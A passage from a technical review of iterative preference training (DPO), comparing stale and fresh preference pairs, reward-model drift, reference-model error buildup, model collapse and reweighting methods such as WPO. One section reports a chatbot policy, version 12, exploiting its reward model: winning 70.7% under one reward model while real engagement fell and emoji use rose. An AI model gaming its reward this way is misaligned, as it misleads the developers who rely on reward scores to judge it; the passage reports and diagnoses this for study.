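Pang and colleagues tested whether more data from the same policy could replace another round. Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with new solutions raised it to 78.0%. The extra pairs from the old policy therefore helped, but only about a third as much as a new round. The second round also had a newer reference model and a second stretch of training, so fresh responses may not explain all of its larger gain.

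Xie's results suggest that wrong labels can look like a problem with old data. Ordinary SPIN treats every generated formula as a rejected response, even if it gives the right result. For example, it trains the policy away from `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` when the reference formula is `SUM(A1:A5)`, and may do the reverse on another example. Between 15% and 20% of the generated formulas were correct but written differently from the reference. Under ordinary SPIN, exact match peaked at 71.9% in the second round, then fell to 71.1% and 70.6%.

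Xie's version runs each formula and compares its result with the reference's. It discards formulas that match the reference exactly or fail to run, gives full weight to those with wrong results, and gives at most a quarter of that weight to those that are written differently but give the correct result. Exact match then kept rising, to 74.9%. If both versions kept the same two rounds of data, the age of the pairs can't explain why exact match declined in only one version.

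### When the prompts become too easy

Training only on fresh data can still reuse old prompts. Pang and colleagues used the same problems in every round and suggest that this limited how much the policy could learn. A problem yields a preference pair only if at least one of the 30 solutions sampled for it is wrong. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all 30 solutions are correct in only 4% of rounds. At 99%, all 30 are correct in 74% of rounds, so the problem usually drops out of training.

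For the last two rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which makes a model's responses more random, in the hope of getting enough wrong solutions. This may have kept up the number of pairs, but a mistake that appears only at a high temperature isn't necessarily one the policy makes in normal use. They measured accuracy by always taking the most likely next token.

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also links saturation in iterative DPO to training problems becoming too easy, and reports that adding new problems continued to improve results. If so, the prompts would be stale rather than the pairs, and emptying the preference buffer wouldn't help.

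The spreadsheet results fit this explanation less well. Formulas with wrong results, which get full weight, fell from about 11.5% of the generated data in the first round to 9.9% in the fourth. That is a drop of about a seventh, while the gain per round fell by two thirds. The remaining mistakes may have been harder to correct, but the policy was still making them.

### When the old policy is too easy to beat

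A system can also use an old policy to generate one response in each new pair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the current policy learns less from these pairs as it improves, because it wins nearly every comparison, even with a mediocre response. Such one-sided comparisons carry little information about how to improve further.

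They tested the idea with iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One version took both responses in each pair from the latest policy, and the other took one from the latest policy and one from the original model. The table gives the win rate against the original model.

| Source of the two responses | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy and latest policy | 86.95 | 91.24 |
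| Latest policy and original model | 86.83 | 89.44 |

The version with the old opponent gained 2.6 points in the third round, compared with 4.3 for the other. Converting the win rates to reward leads under Bradley-Terry removes part of the ceiling effect, and the version with the old opponent then gains 56% as much as the other. The gap is small, though. Each of these win rates would have a standard error of about one point on a test of about 800 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval.

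Chen and colleagues put more emphasis on average reward, where they describe a much larger difference. Their round-three figures seem to be swapped. They report −2.63 for the version with two current responses and −0.02 for the version with the old opponent, but their text describes the opposite pattern, and their main results list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO. If the two figures are swapped back, average reward rose by 3.3 points with current responses and by 1.5 with the old opponent.

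The result has limited relevance to a preference buffer. A stored pair from round one contains two responses from the same early policy, so the gap between them doesn't widen during training. The problem arises when a system stores old responses individually and pairs them with new ones, as Rho and colleagues did in their robot experiments.

### When the two responses become too alike

The opposite problem occurs when a policy has become consistently good and generates both responses, because its best and worst samples may hardly differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, observed this in self-rewarding training, where the policy judges its own responses. They had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from successive rounds, so that changes in the policy's judgement wouldn't affect the comparison. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap between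 chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this could stop training. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\rVert\le C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

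The left side is the size of the bracketed term in the DPO gradient. It must approach zero as the representations converge, if $C$ stays bounded. But real responses never become identical, and optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients, so the bound doesn't show that training stopped because the gradient shrank.

A narrower gap also makes labels less reliable. Suppose a judge's score for each response has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true gap is 0.9 points, the judge ranks the two responses correctly 90% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the judge is right only 56% of the time. The policy would then train on almost random labels, even though every response was fresh.

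To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues brought back the original model. In each round, the current policy and the original model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current policy scores all 14. The chosen response is the highest-scoring of the current policy's seven, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of all 14. Their full method also trains a temporary next-round model to find better chosen responses, but they tested the use of the original model separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

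| Round | Both responses from the current policy | Rejected response may come from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 14.35 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 20.96 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 24.75 |
| 4 | 19.92 | 25.73 |

Adding the original model's responses raised the final length-controlled win rate by 5.8 points. Without length control, the win rate rose by 9.4 points, from 19.69% to 29.06%, so longer answers account for some of that gain. The version with the added responses also chose its rejected response from 14 candidates instead of seven, and the worst of 14 tends to be worse than the worst of seven even when they all come from the same model. A run with 14 responses from the current policy would have separated the effect of having more candidates from the effect of using the original model.

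Restoring the contrast didn't prevent a slowdown. With the original model's responses, successive rounds gained 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points. The ordinary version gained 2.4 points in the last round, despite its much narrower score gap. Similar responses therefore seem to lower the level training reaches, but they don't fully explain why progress levels off.

The experiment in which an old opponent slowed progress used old responses differently and had a different judge, which may explain why these results appear to contradict it. Chen and colleagues always took one response from the original model, while Wang and colleagues used one only if it scored below everything the current policy wrote. In the main self-rewarding runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy judged itself, so wide gaps probably prevented many labelling errors. The other experiment used a separately trained reward model, which may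 have been able to rank two good responses.

Judge quality can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' full method also outperformed ordinary self-rewarding training when external judges with 6 and 13 billion parameters did the scoring. Their policy also had more room to improve. An old response may work as a negative example early in training and become too easy later, but neither study ran long enough to find such a turning point.

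### When the reward model falls behind

Labels also get worse if the reward model can't accurately score the policy's current responses. Nie and colleagues measured this for Meta's social chatbots in late 2024. They trained reward models, each on all the human comparisons collected up to a given date, and tested each one on four batches of comparisons. Annotators made these comparisons by ranking responses in existing conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which the reward model's preference matched the annotators'.

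| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing within 25 days. When annotators chatted with the language model and ranked its replies during the conversation, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

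Annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another, so these figures don't show that 43% of the September model's labels on the October batch were wrong. If annotators gave the wrong label 20% of the time, independently of the reward model's errors, measured scores of 72.5% and 57.2% would correspond to true accuracies of about 88% and 62%, a larger fall than the measured one.

The policy's improvement may not be the only reason accuracy fell. The September reward model scored about the same in December as in October, whereas its accuracy should have kept dropping if the policy's gradual changes were the cause. Users, characters and annotation questions also changed over time, and Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

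The last row is the most relevant to buffers. The December model learnt the new batch without losing accuracy on the old ones, so the old comparisons didn't stop the reward model from adapting. The experiment doesn't show that the old comparisons were necessary, because no model was trained on only the latest batch.

The same project had a clear case of a policy exploiting its reward model. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model for user traffic, but only 43.7% according to the one for internal traffic. Successful versions typically won 50% to 65% on the user-traffic model. In the A/B test with real users, engagement breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, until Nie and colleagues changed the annotation guidelines and the training data.

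They concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Stale pairs are an unlikely cause, because the reinforcement learning stage used new responses. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, treat anything above 65% as a warning, and watch for disagreement between the two reward models. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. This is one failure in one product, and the 65% limit is a rule of thumb from a few releases.

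### When errors build up in the reference model

In most of these systems, each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. Fu and Xue argue that this lets mistakes accumulate, because whatever the policy learns from a wrong label becomes part of the next round's starting point. They varied only the share of labels they swapped. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, and the last column shows the third round of their own method.

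| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

The best evidence on what causes a decline comes from comparing clean and noisy labels. With clean labels, the ordinary system improved in all three rounds, even though its reference model changed each round. When 10% or 30% of labels were wrong, it got worse in round three. So changing the reference model was not enough on its own to lower performance within three rounds.

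The 50% row complicates Fu and Xue's explanation, however. Half the labels were wrong, so the labels as a whole carried no information, yet after three rounds of training on them the policy was only one point below the starting model. Random errors don't seem to do much damage just by accumulating. In theory they should partly cancel, since errors in different rounds are independent, whereas a biased reward model repeats the same errors every round. A real system with biased labels could therefore behave worse than this experiment suggests.

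Their method builds the reference from several past policies instead of the latest one. It takes a weighted average of the checkpoints' parameters,

$$\theta^*=\sum_t\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad \alpha_t\ge0,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1$$

and learns the weights $\alpha_t$ from preference pairs while the checkpoints stay frozen. A further term in the loss discourages it from putting all the weight on one checkpoint. When Fu and Xue removed that term, the weights did concentrate on one checkpoint, and the round-three win rate fell from 68.4% to 63.0%.

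With 10% of labels swapped, the learned average reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% in round three, compared with 31.6% for a simple average and 23.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. Including older policies in the reference can therefore prevent the decline without any old pairs in the training data.

The merged reference probably does more than correct labelling errors. It raised the round-three win rate by 8.7 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 6.9 points when none were, possibly because an average of checkpoints stays closer to the original model, which limits the compounding that repeated resets cause. Fu and Xue didn't compare the merged reference with the simplest alternative, which is to keep the original model as the reference throughout.

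Correcting for bad labels also helped. Fu and Xue tested rDPO, a version of the loss that allows for a given rate of swapped labels. It reached a win rate of 65.9%, which is 6.2 points above ordinary iterative DPO in round three and 2.5 points below the merged reference.

### How to find the cause in a running system

Several of these causes can occur together. Similar responses are harder to rank, wrong labels then push the policy in the wrong direction, and the next reference model inherits the result. Each cause still has its own test:

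| Suspected cause | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs | train two copies of one checkpoint, one on new pairs and one on the whole buffer | the copy trained on new pairs scores higher |
| Easy prompts | the share of prompts that yield a pair | the share falls, and unseen prompts restore the gains |
| Weak opponent | how often the current policy beats the old one in mixed pairs | it wins almost always, and two current responses work better |
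| Similar responses | the score gap within pairs, according to a fixed outside judge | the gap shrinks from round to round |
| Outdated reward model | its agreement with people on the policy's latest responses | agreement falls while reward keeps rising |
| Moving reference | repeat the failed round with the original model or an average of checkpoints as the reference | the decline disappears |

Checking the labels first makes sense because it needs no extra training. With 200 newly labelled comparisons, the standard error of the reward model's accuracy is about 3.5 points, small enough to detect a fall like the one from 72.5% to 57.2%. Developers should compare the accuracy with how often two people agree on the same pairs, since the reward model can't be expected to do much better than that. Between rounds of human labelling, a second reward model trained on different data is a useful check.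 If the policy's win rate rises under one reward model and falls under the other, as it did for version 12, the policy is probably exploiting the one that shows the rise.

In the test for old pairs, both copies should start from the same checkpoint and use the same reference model. They should also train for the same number of steps, or the copy with the larger buffer will get more training. The judge that compares them shouldn't be the reward model that labelled the pairs, and the comparison should control for answer length. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the average answer from iterative DPO grew from 1,645 to 2,257 characters between the first and third rounds.

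Detecting small differences also takes many prompts. Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point with 5,000 prompts per copy, if the two results are treated as independent. Testing both copies on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Repeating the training with different random seeds also matters, because adding prompts doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

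The test of the reference model should reuse the exact pairs from the round that failed. If the developers generate new pairs, a recovery could come from better labels or different responses, so they still wouldn't know whether the reference model caused the failure.

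## What is lost when old pairs are thrown away?

Deleting old pairs can narrow the training data, let the policy forget skills it learnt early, and discard information about the reward that took many comparisons to collect. There is some evidence for each loss, but little of it comes from systems that kept stale pairs. Developers usually fixed the problem by keeping something other than old pairs, such as an old checkpoint or a set of trusted labels, which a system with a short buffer can also do.

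### Variety in the training data

As a policy improves, its samples tend to become more alike. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, using three rounds of DPO and resetting the reference model each round. The share of correct solutions among the samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, while the samples quickly lost variety.

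In each round they drew 30 solutions to every problem, then paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. They tried drawing all 30 from the current policy, and also 20 from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two test sets.

| Source of the 30 solutions | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
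| Current policy only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| Current policy and previous policy | 83.9 | 51.2 |

When training used only samples from the current policy, accuracy on MATH, the harder test, stopped improving in the third round. The gap of 1.7 points on its 5,000 problems is suggestive, since each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The gap of 0.8 points on GSM8K's 1,319 problems could easily be due to chance.

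The older policy helps partly because it still makes mistakes. Suppose the current policy solves a problem 95% of the time and the previous one solved it 80% of the time. Thirty samples from the current policy include at least one wrong solution 79% of the time. With 20 samples from the current policy and 10 from the previous one, this rises to 96%. But about two thirds of the wrong solutions then come from the older policy, so training on a pair may correct a mistake that the current policy has almost stopped making.

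Xiong and colleagues sampled new solutions from an old model rather than reusing old pairs. Each round used a different third of the problems, so a wrong solution stored in round one couldn't have been used in a pair for a round-three problem. Their method needs one extra checkpoint but no data from earlier rounds in the buffer. Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding system also used an old checkpoint, taking rejected responses from the original model.

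Adjusting $\beta$ is another way to preserve variety. With $\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1, the final scores fell to 81.7 and 50.1, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a faster loss of variety. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy improved too slowly and reached 82.8 and 49.7. They also found that models given more than 16 attempts at each problem solved similar shares of the problems before and after preference training. This makes the loss of variety look less serious than the training data alone would suggest.

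### Skills the policy learnt early

*Llama 2* (2023) contains the best-known account of a model losing a skill because its developers used only recent data. Meta had its chat model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and then trained the chat model to imitate it. Up to the third version, Meta trained each version only on answers from the one before. The third version was better overall but had got worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance.

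Meta's account gives no figures, and Meta noticed the problem by reading the model's output. The account also concerns training by imitation, which suits old answers better than DPO does. A good rhyme is still worth imitating whichever version of the model wrote it, but the model learns only the difference between two responses from a DPO pair.

With a fixed reference, old DPO pairs can correct some forgetting automatically. In an earlier example, a pair with a margin of 30 at $\beta=0.1$ had a weight of 0.047. If later training reduces its margin to 5, the weight rises about eightfold, to 0.38. If the developers reset the reference each round, every old pair starts the round with a weight of 0.5, so forgotten comparisons initially get no more weight than remembered ones. Even with a fixed reference, the weight may not rise when the model loses a skill. If both responses become less probable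 by the same factor, the margin stays at 30 and the weight stays low.

Developers can often recover a fading skill without old answers if they keep prompts that call for it. If the policy still rhymes correctly in 10% of its attempts, 30 new samples will include at least one correctly rhymed poem 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance is 45%, and at 0.1% it is only 3%. Old answers are therefore hard to replace only when the skill has almost disappeared, and a short test of each important skill after every round should reveal the decline before then.

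*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this kind of forgetting is common. It reports that models often lose the ability to solve problems they answered correctly earlier in training, under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Its remedy is to draw answers from several checkpoints after training, which also requires stored weights but no stored pairs. Measuring this forgetting requires several attempts per problem, because a model with a constant 50% chance of solving a problem will pass one single-attempt test and fail the next a quarter of the time without having forgotten anything.

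### An anchor of trusted labels

If the policy labels its own pairs, older pairs may have the most reliable labels in the buffer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using a system called DICE that starts from a model already trained with DPO. In each round, the model writes 16 responses to every prompt and uses its own implicit reward, with a length penalty, to select the best and worst. DICE then mixes these new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the model's original DPO training.

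Chen and colleagues varied the share of UltraFeedback pairs in the mixture. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where Zephyr-7B started at 12.69% and Llama-3-8B at 18.20%.

| Share of UltraFeedback pairs | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.88 | 26.93 |
| 10% | not tested | 27.55 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 24.78 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 23.59 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 22.57 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 22.50 |

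An equal mixture of old and new pairs worked best for Zephyr. Llama-3 gained only 0.6 points from a 10% share of old pairs and did worse with any larger share. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3 scored 39.1 with either no old pairs or a 10% share, and Zephyr's advantage of 0.8 points was within the confidence intervals. Zephyr also did worse with a 25% share than with none, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

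The scores appear to come from the better of two rounds. After the first round, Zephyr scored 18.88 without old pairs and 19.03 with an equal mixture, which is practically the same. Only the mixture seems to have produced a further gain in the second round. That fits the idea that old pairs prevent forgetting, since the effects of forgetting take time to appear. But the protection didn't last into a third round, when DICE's win rate fell to 14.02% for Zephyr and 20.61% for Llama-3, even with old pairs in the mixture. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed.

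These results support keeping a fixed seed set more than keeping pairs from every round. The UltraFeedback pairs came from a curated dataset, while pairs from earlier rounds of DICE would have labels from an earlier version of the same imperfect judge. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on only 69.8% of a sample of new pairs, so better labels could help considerably. Chen and colleagues note that a policy needs fewer old pairs when its generated data are better, so a system with an accurate outside reward model may need very few.

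Relying on the seed set alone is risky. After a second round of training only on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's win rate fell to about 5%, well below its starting point, with either a fixed or an updated reference model. Llama-3's win rate did not collapse in this way.

### Information about the reward

Theoretical guarantees for iterative preference learning usually assume that the learner fits all the pairs collected so far. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* shows why this matters for its algorithm, GSHF. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two responses, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The learner's uncertainty about the comparison is

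$$\lVert z\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

The sum covers the stored comparisons, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Each stored comparison makes $\Sigma$ larger in one direction and so reduces the uncertainty about similar comparisons in future. If there are $d$ features, the uncertainty can exceed a threshold $c$ at most this many times:

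$$\frac{3d}{\ln(1+c^2)}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda\ln(1+c^2)}\right)$$

With $d=100$, $c=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the limit is about 390, however long training continues. Emptying the store restarts the count, because the learner can again be just as uncertain about comparisons it had already learned. If it starts afresh ten times, the limit is ten times as high. By keeping all its data, GSHF can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with a number of comparisons that grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

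*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a related guarantee for XPO, a variant of DPO with an extra term that encourages exploration. XPO also fits every pair collected so far. Xiong and colleagues extend the GSHF analysis to multi-turn tasks, again fitting all past data.

These proofs assume that the judge's standard never changes. Suppose people prefer detailed answers to concise ones in 70% of 10,000 early comparisons. The developers then change the guidelines, and people prefer the detailed answers in only 30% of 2,000 later comparisons. A learner that uses all 12,000 comparisons estimates the preference for detailed answers at 63% and wrongly favours them. A learner that uses only the later comparisons estimates it at 30%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

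The proofs also require a model class rich enough to contain the true reward or, for XPO, the best policy. Without that, old pairs can mislead a reward model even though their labels are still correct. For example, suppose the model can learn only whether longer answers are better or worse. If the early policy's answers were too short and the current policy's are too long, the old pairs push the model to score longer answers higher, which is the wrong rule for the responses the policy now writes.

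Large reward models are less limited than this. Although Meta's December reward model trained on all batches of preference data for its social chatbots together, it learnt the newest preferences without losing accuracy on older batches. The argument for keeping all the old pairs is therefore stronger for a reward model than for a policy, whose weights also retain some of what it learnt.

Researchers who prove these guarantees may still train on much less than the full history. Xiong and colleagues' best checkpoints typically came after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs each, or 4,800 to 19,200 pairs. Each round generated 15,000 to 20,000 new pairs, so training used no more than about one round's worth.

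### Preferences that go in circles

Old policies can also be useful opponents when the judge's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to concise ones, friendly answers to detailed ones, and concise answers to friendly ones, as in rock-paper-scissors. In each round, the new policy adopts whichever style does best against its opponents, and keeps the previous policy's style in a tie. The table shows what happens if the first policy is concise.

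| Opponents | Styles of the first seven policies |
|---|---|
| Latest policy | concise, detailed, friendly, concise, detailed, friendly, concise |
| Last two policies | concise, detailed, detailed, friendly, friendly, concise, concise |
| All past policies | concise, detailed, detailed, detailed, friendly, friendly, friendly |

When each policy trains against only the latest one, it always beats its predecessor, but the fourth policy is the same as the first. Against the first policy, the second wins 100% of the time, the third 0%, and the fourth 50%. Training against the latest two policies doubles the length of the cycle but doesn't stop it.

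Training against all past policies slowly brings each of the three styles towards a third of the history, a mix that no single style can beat on average. The first ten policies are 10% concise, 30% detailed and 60% friendly, and after 199 policies the shares are 28%, 33% and 39%. The latest policy keeps switching styles, at longer and longer intervals, so to benefit, developers would have to deploy a mixture of past policies or limit each update so that the policy itself can settle on a mixture of styles. Iterative DPO often runs for only three to five rounds, which is far too few for the shares to even out.

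Most systems also limit this problem by using a reward model to label pairs. The model gives each response a score, so its labels can't be cyclic. If a friendly response scores above a detailed one, and the detailed one above a concise one, the friendly one must score above the concise one. Cycles can arise only if the judge compares responses directly or its standard changes between rounds. The risk of cycles is therefore a weak reason to keep old pairs in most reward-model pipelines.

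Alami and colleagues got slightly higher scores with a window of two past policies than with one, but their results don't show that cyclic preferences were the problem. SPIN always takes its chosen responses from a fixed dataset, so the target stays the same and the judge never ranks one policy against another.

Averaging over all past policies is the same as using a window of two until the third iteration, so their short runs are a weak test of full averaging. They also trained a separate generator to match their reference model's blend of the previous and original policies, and performance got worse from the second iteration on. So some ways of mixing past policies don't help.

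### Does replacing data cause model collapse?

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when each generation of a model trains on the output of the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors keep growing if each generation's synthetic data replace the earlier data, but stay bounded if developers add the synthetic data to all the earlier data, including the original real data.

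A simple example shows why. Suppose a model estimates the average of a quantity from $n$ real measurements with a variance of 1. It then generates $n$ synthetic measurements around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. Each replacement adds an independent error, so after $t$ generations the variance of the estimate is $t/n$. If each model instead learns from all the data so far, the new batch makes up a shrinking share of the total, and the variance is

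$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6n}\approx\frac{1.64}{n}$$

After ten generations, the variance is $10/n$ with replacement and about $1.55/n$ with accumulation. A rolling buffer falls in between. If the model learns from the last $K$ batches, the variance eventually grows by $4/\big((K+1)^2n\big)$ per generation. For $K=2$, that is 44% of the growth rate under replacement, and for $K=3$ it is 25%. A short window therefore slows the drift considerably but can't stop it, because the real data eventually leave the buffer.

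Later work qualified the result. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their test for collapse is stricter, because a model whose error stays bounded still fails if the error never shrinks to zero. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, kept all past data but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size, and found that quality declined slowly instead of collapsing. Their set-up resembles an accumulating preference buffer with a fixed number of training steps per round.

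The comparison with iterative DPO is only partly valid. In the model-collapse experiments, each model is trained to imitate the previous one's output, and nothing corrects its errors. In iterative DPO, the judge adds new information by ranking fresh responses, so responses that repeat a mistake the policy picked up in one round can be ranked lower in the next. The theory also relies on the original real data to limit errors. The first round's pairs in iterative DPO were usually model-generated too, so keeping them doesn't limit errors in the same way.

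The parallel is closer for self-rewarding systems, where the policy both writes and judges the responses. Errors can then feed back into the labels with no outside correction. Even there, keeping a seed set with human labels would guard against this better than keeping a long history of the policy's own judgements.

### What a discarded label costs

The financial case for keeping pairs depends mostly on whether humans or machines labelled them. Suppose a system collects 20,000 pairs in each of five rounds, and each comparison costs $1 from a human or one cent from a machine. Human labels would cost $100,000 in total and machine labels $1,000, not counting the cost of generating the responses. Developers can usually afford to replace machine labels, but replacing human labels costs much more and takes annotators' time.

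The loss from throwing away old pairs is the cost of replacing what the policy would still have learnt from them, not their original price, because the policy has already trained on them at least once. If the policy has learnt a pair well under a fixed reference, that cost may be very small, even if the label was expensive.

Human labels can also stay useful for training a reward model after the policy stops training on them. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train its reward models, whose accuracy was still rising as Meta added data. Meta also kept open-source comparisons in the training mixture because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. A reward model trained on old human judgements can help label thousands of new responses, which is probably a better use of those judgements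 than another pass of DPO over the original pairs.

Storing old pairs takes little disk space. Meta's comparisons averaged about 1,030 tokens each, counting the earlier dialogue and both responses, so all 1.4 million come to roughly 1.5 billion tokens, or about 6 gigabytes of plain text at four bytes per token. Developers can therefore remove pairs from the training buffer but keep them on disk, with their labels and the checkpoints that generated them, in case they are useful in a later round.

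## Can old pairs be reweighted, filtered or relabelled instead of dropped?

Developers can keep an old pair and change its weight, its label or one of its responses. Most published methods recover only part of the advantage of fresh responses. One method, Humanline, matched online training in its tests, but none of those tests used pairs left over from earlier rounds. The chat tests used responses from other models, and the maths tests used the policy's own responses, refreshed every 64 steps.

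A rolling buffer is already a crude form of weighting, since it gives pairs from the last $K$ rounds a weight of 1 and all older pairs a weight of 0. A smoother rule would halve a pair's weight with each round of age, so that the newest pairs carry about half of the total weight and the previous round's pairs about a quarter. Both rules treat all pairs of the same age alike, although training may have changed how the policy writes poems far more than how it does arithmetic. A finer rule would base a pair's weight on how likely the current policy is to write the responses in it.

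### Importance weights

Importance weighting does this by comparing the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the pair:

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The judge's preference cancels out because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. With enough old pairs, the weighted average loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy, so the method has no bias.

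Reweighting old pairs gives high-variance updates because each weight is a product of probability ratios over every token in a response. For a 200-token response, a drop of 0.05 in log-probability per token gives a weight of about 0.00005, while a rise of the same size gives about 22,000. A few pairs with large weights then determine most of the update.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two standard remedies. One, flattening, raises the weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The other divides by a mixture of the old and new probabilities instead of the old probability alone. The table compares them with a length-normalised weight, which uses the average change per token instead of the total.

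| Weight on one 200-token response | After a fall of 0.05 per token | After a rise of 0.05 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | 0.007 | 148 |
| Ratio to an equal mixture of old and new | 0.00009 | 2.0 |
| Length-normalised | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Rolling buffer, while the pair is in it | 1 | 1 |

Length normalisation is the same as flattening with $\eta=1/200$. It removes nearly all the variance but also nearly all the correction, so the training data stay almost as outdated as before.

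Even slow drift makes the full ratio impractical. Suppose the old policy's responses have lost an average of 0.005 in log-probability per token under the current policy, or 2 in total for a pair of 200-token responses. If the log weights are normally distributed, their variance must be 4, and the weighted pairs provide $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, as much information as the same number of fresh pairs. A buffer of 20,000 pairs would then be worth about 370 fresh ones. Flattening the weights by raising them to the power $\eta=0.5$ increases the effective number to about 7,400 but introduces some bias.

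The mixture ratio matches a buffer in which half the pairs are fresh. It caps every weight at 2, which limits the variance. But once the policy has drifted by 0.05 per token, most old pairs have weights near 0 and the fresh pairs have weights near 2, so exact weighting would have almost the same effect as dropping the old pairs.

### Weighting by the current policy alone

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, proposed a weight that needs no record of the old policy. Their method, weighted preference optimisation, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight for each response:

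$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

WPO weights each stored pair by the current policy's probability of writing both responses. It derives this weight from an imaginary procedure in which the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the developers keep them only if that exact pair already exists in the dataset. Repeated indefinitely, this would select each stored pair in proportion to that probability. Using the probability as a weight avoids waiting for the policy to write the pairs.

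Zhou and colleagues use the length-normalised probability. They treat the weight as a constant when they compute the gradient, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by making both responses less likely.

They also correct for differences in the policy's confidence. When many continuations are reasonable, even the policy's own responses have low probabilities, and WPO would count them less. The default weight therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that position:

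$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Suppose the policy splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens at every position of one response, and evenly at every position of another. Typical responses from the policy would have weights of 0.72 and 0.50 without the correction, and 0.88 and 1.00 with it.

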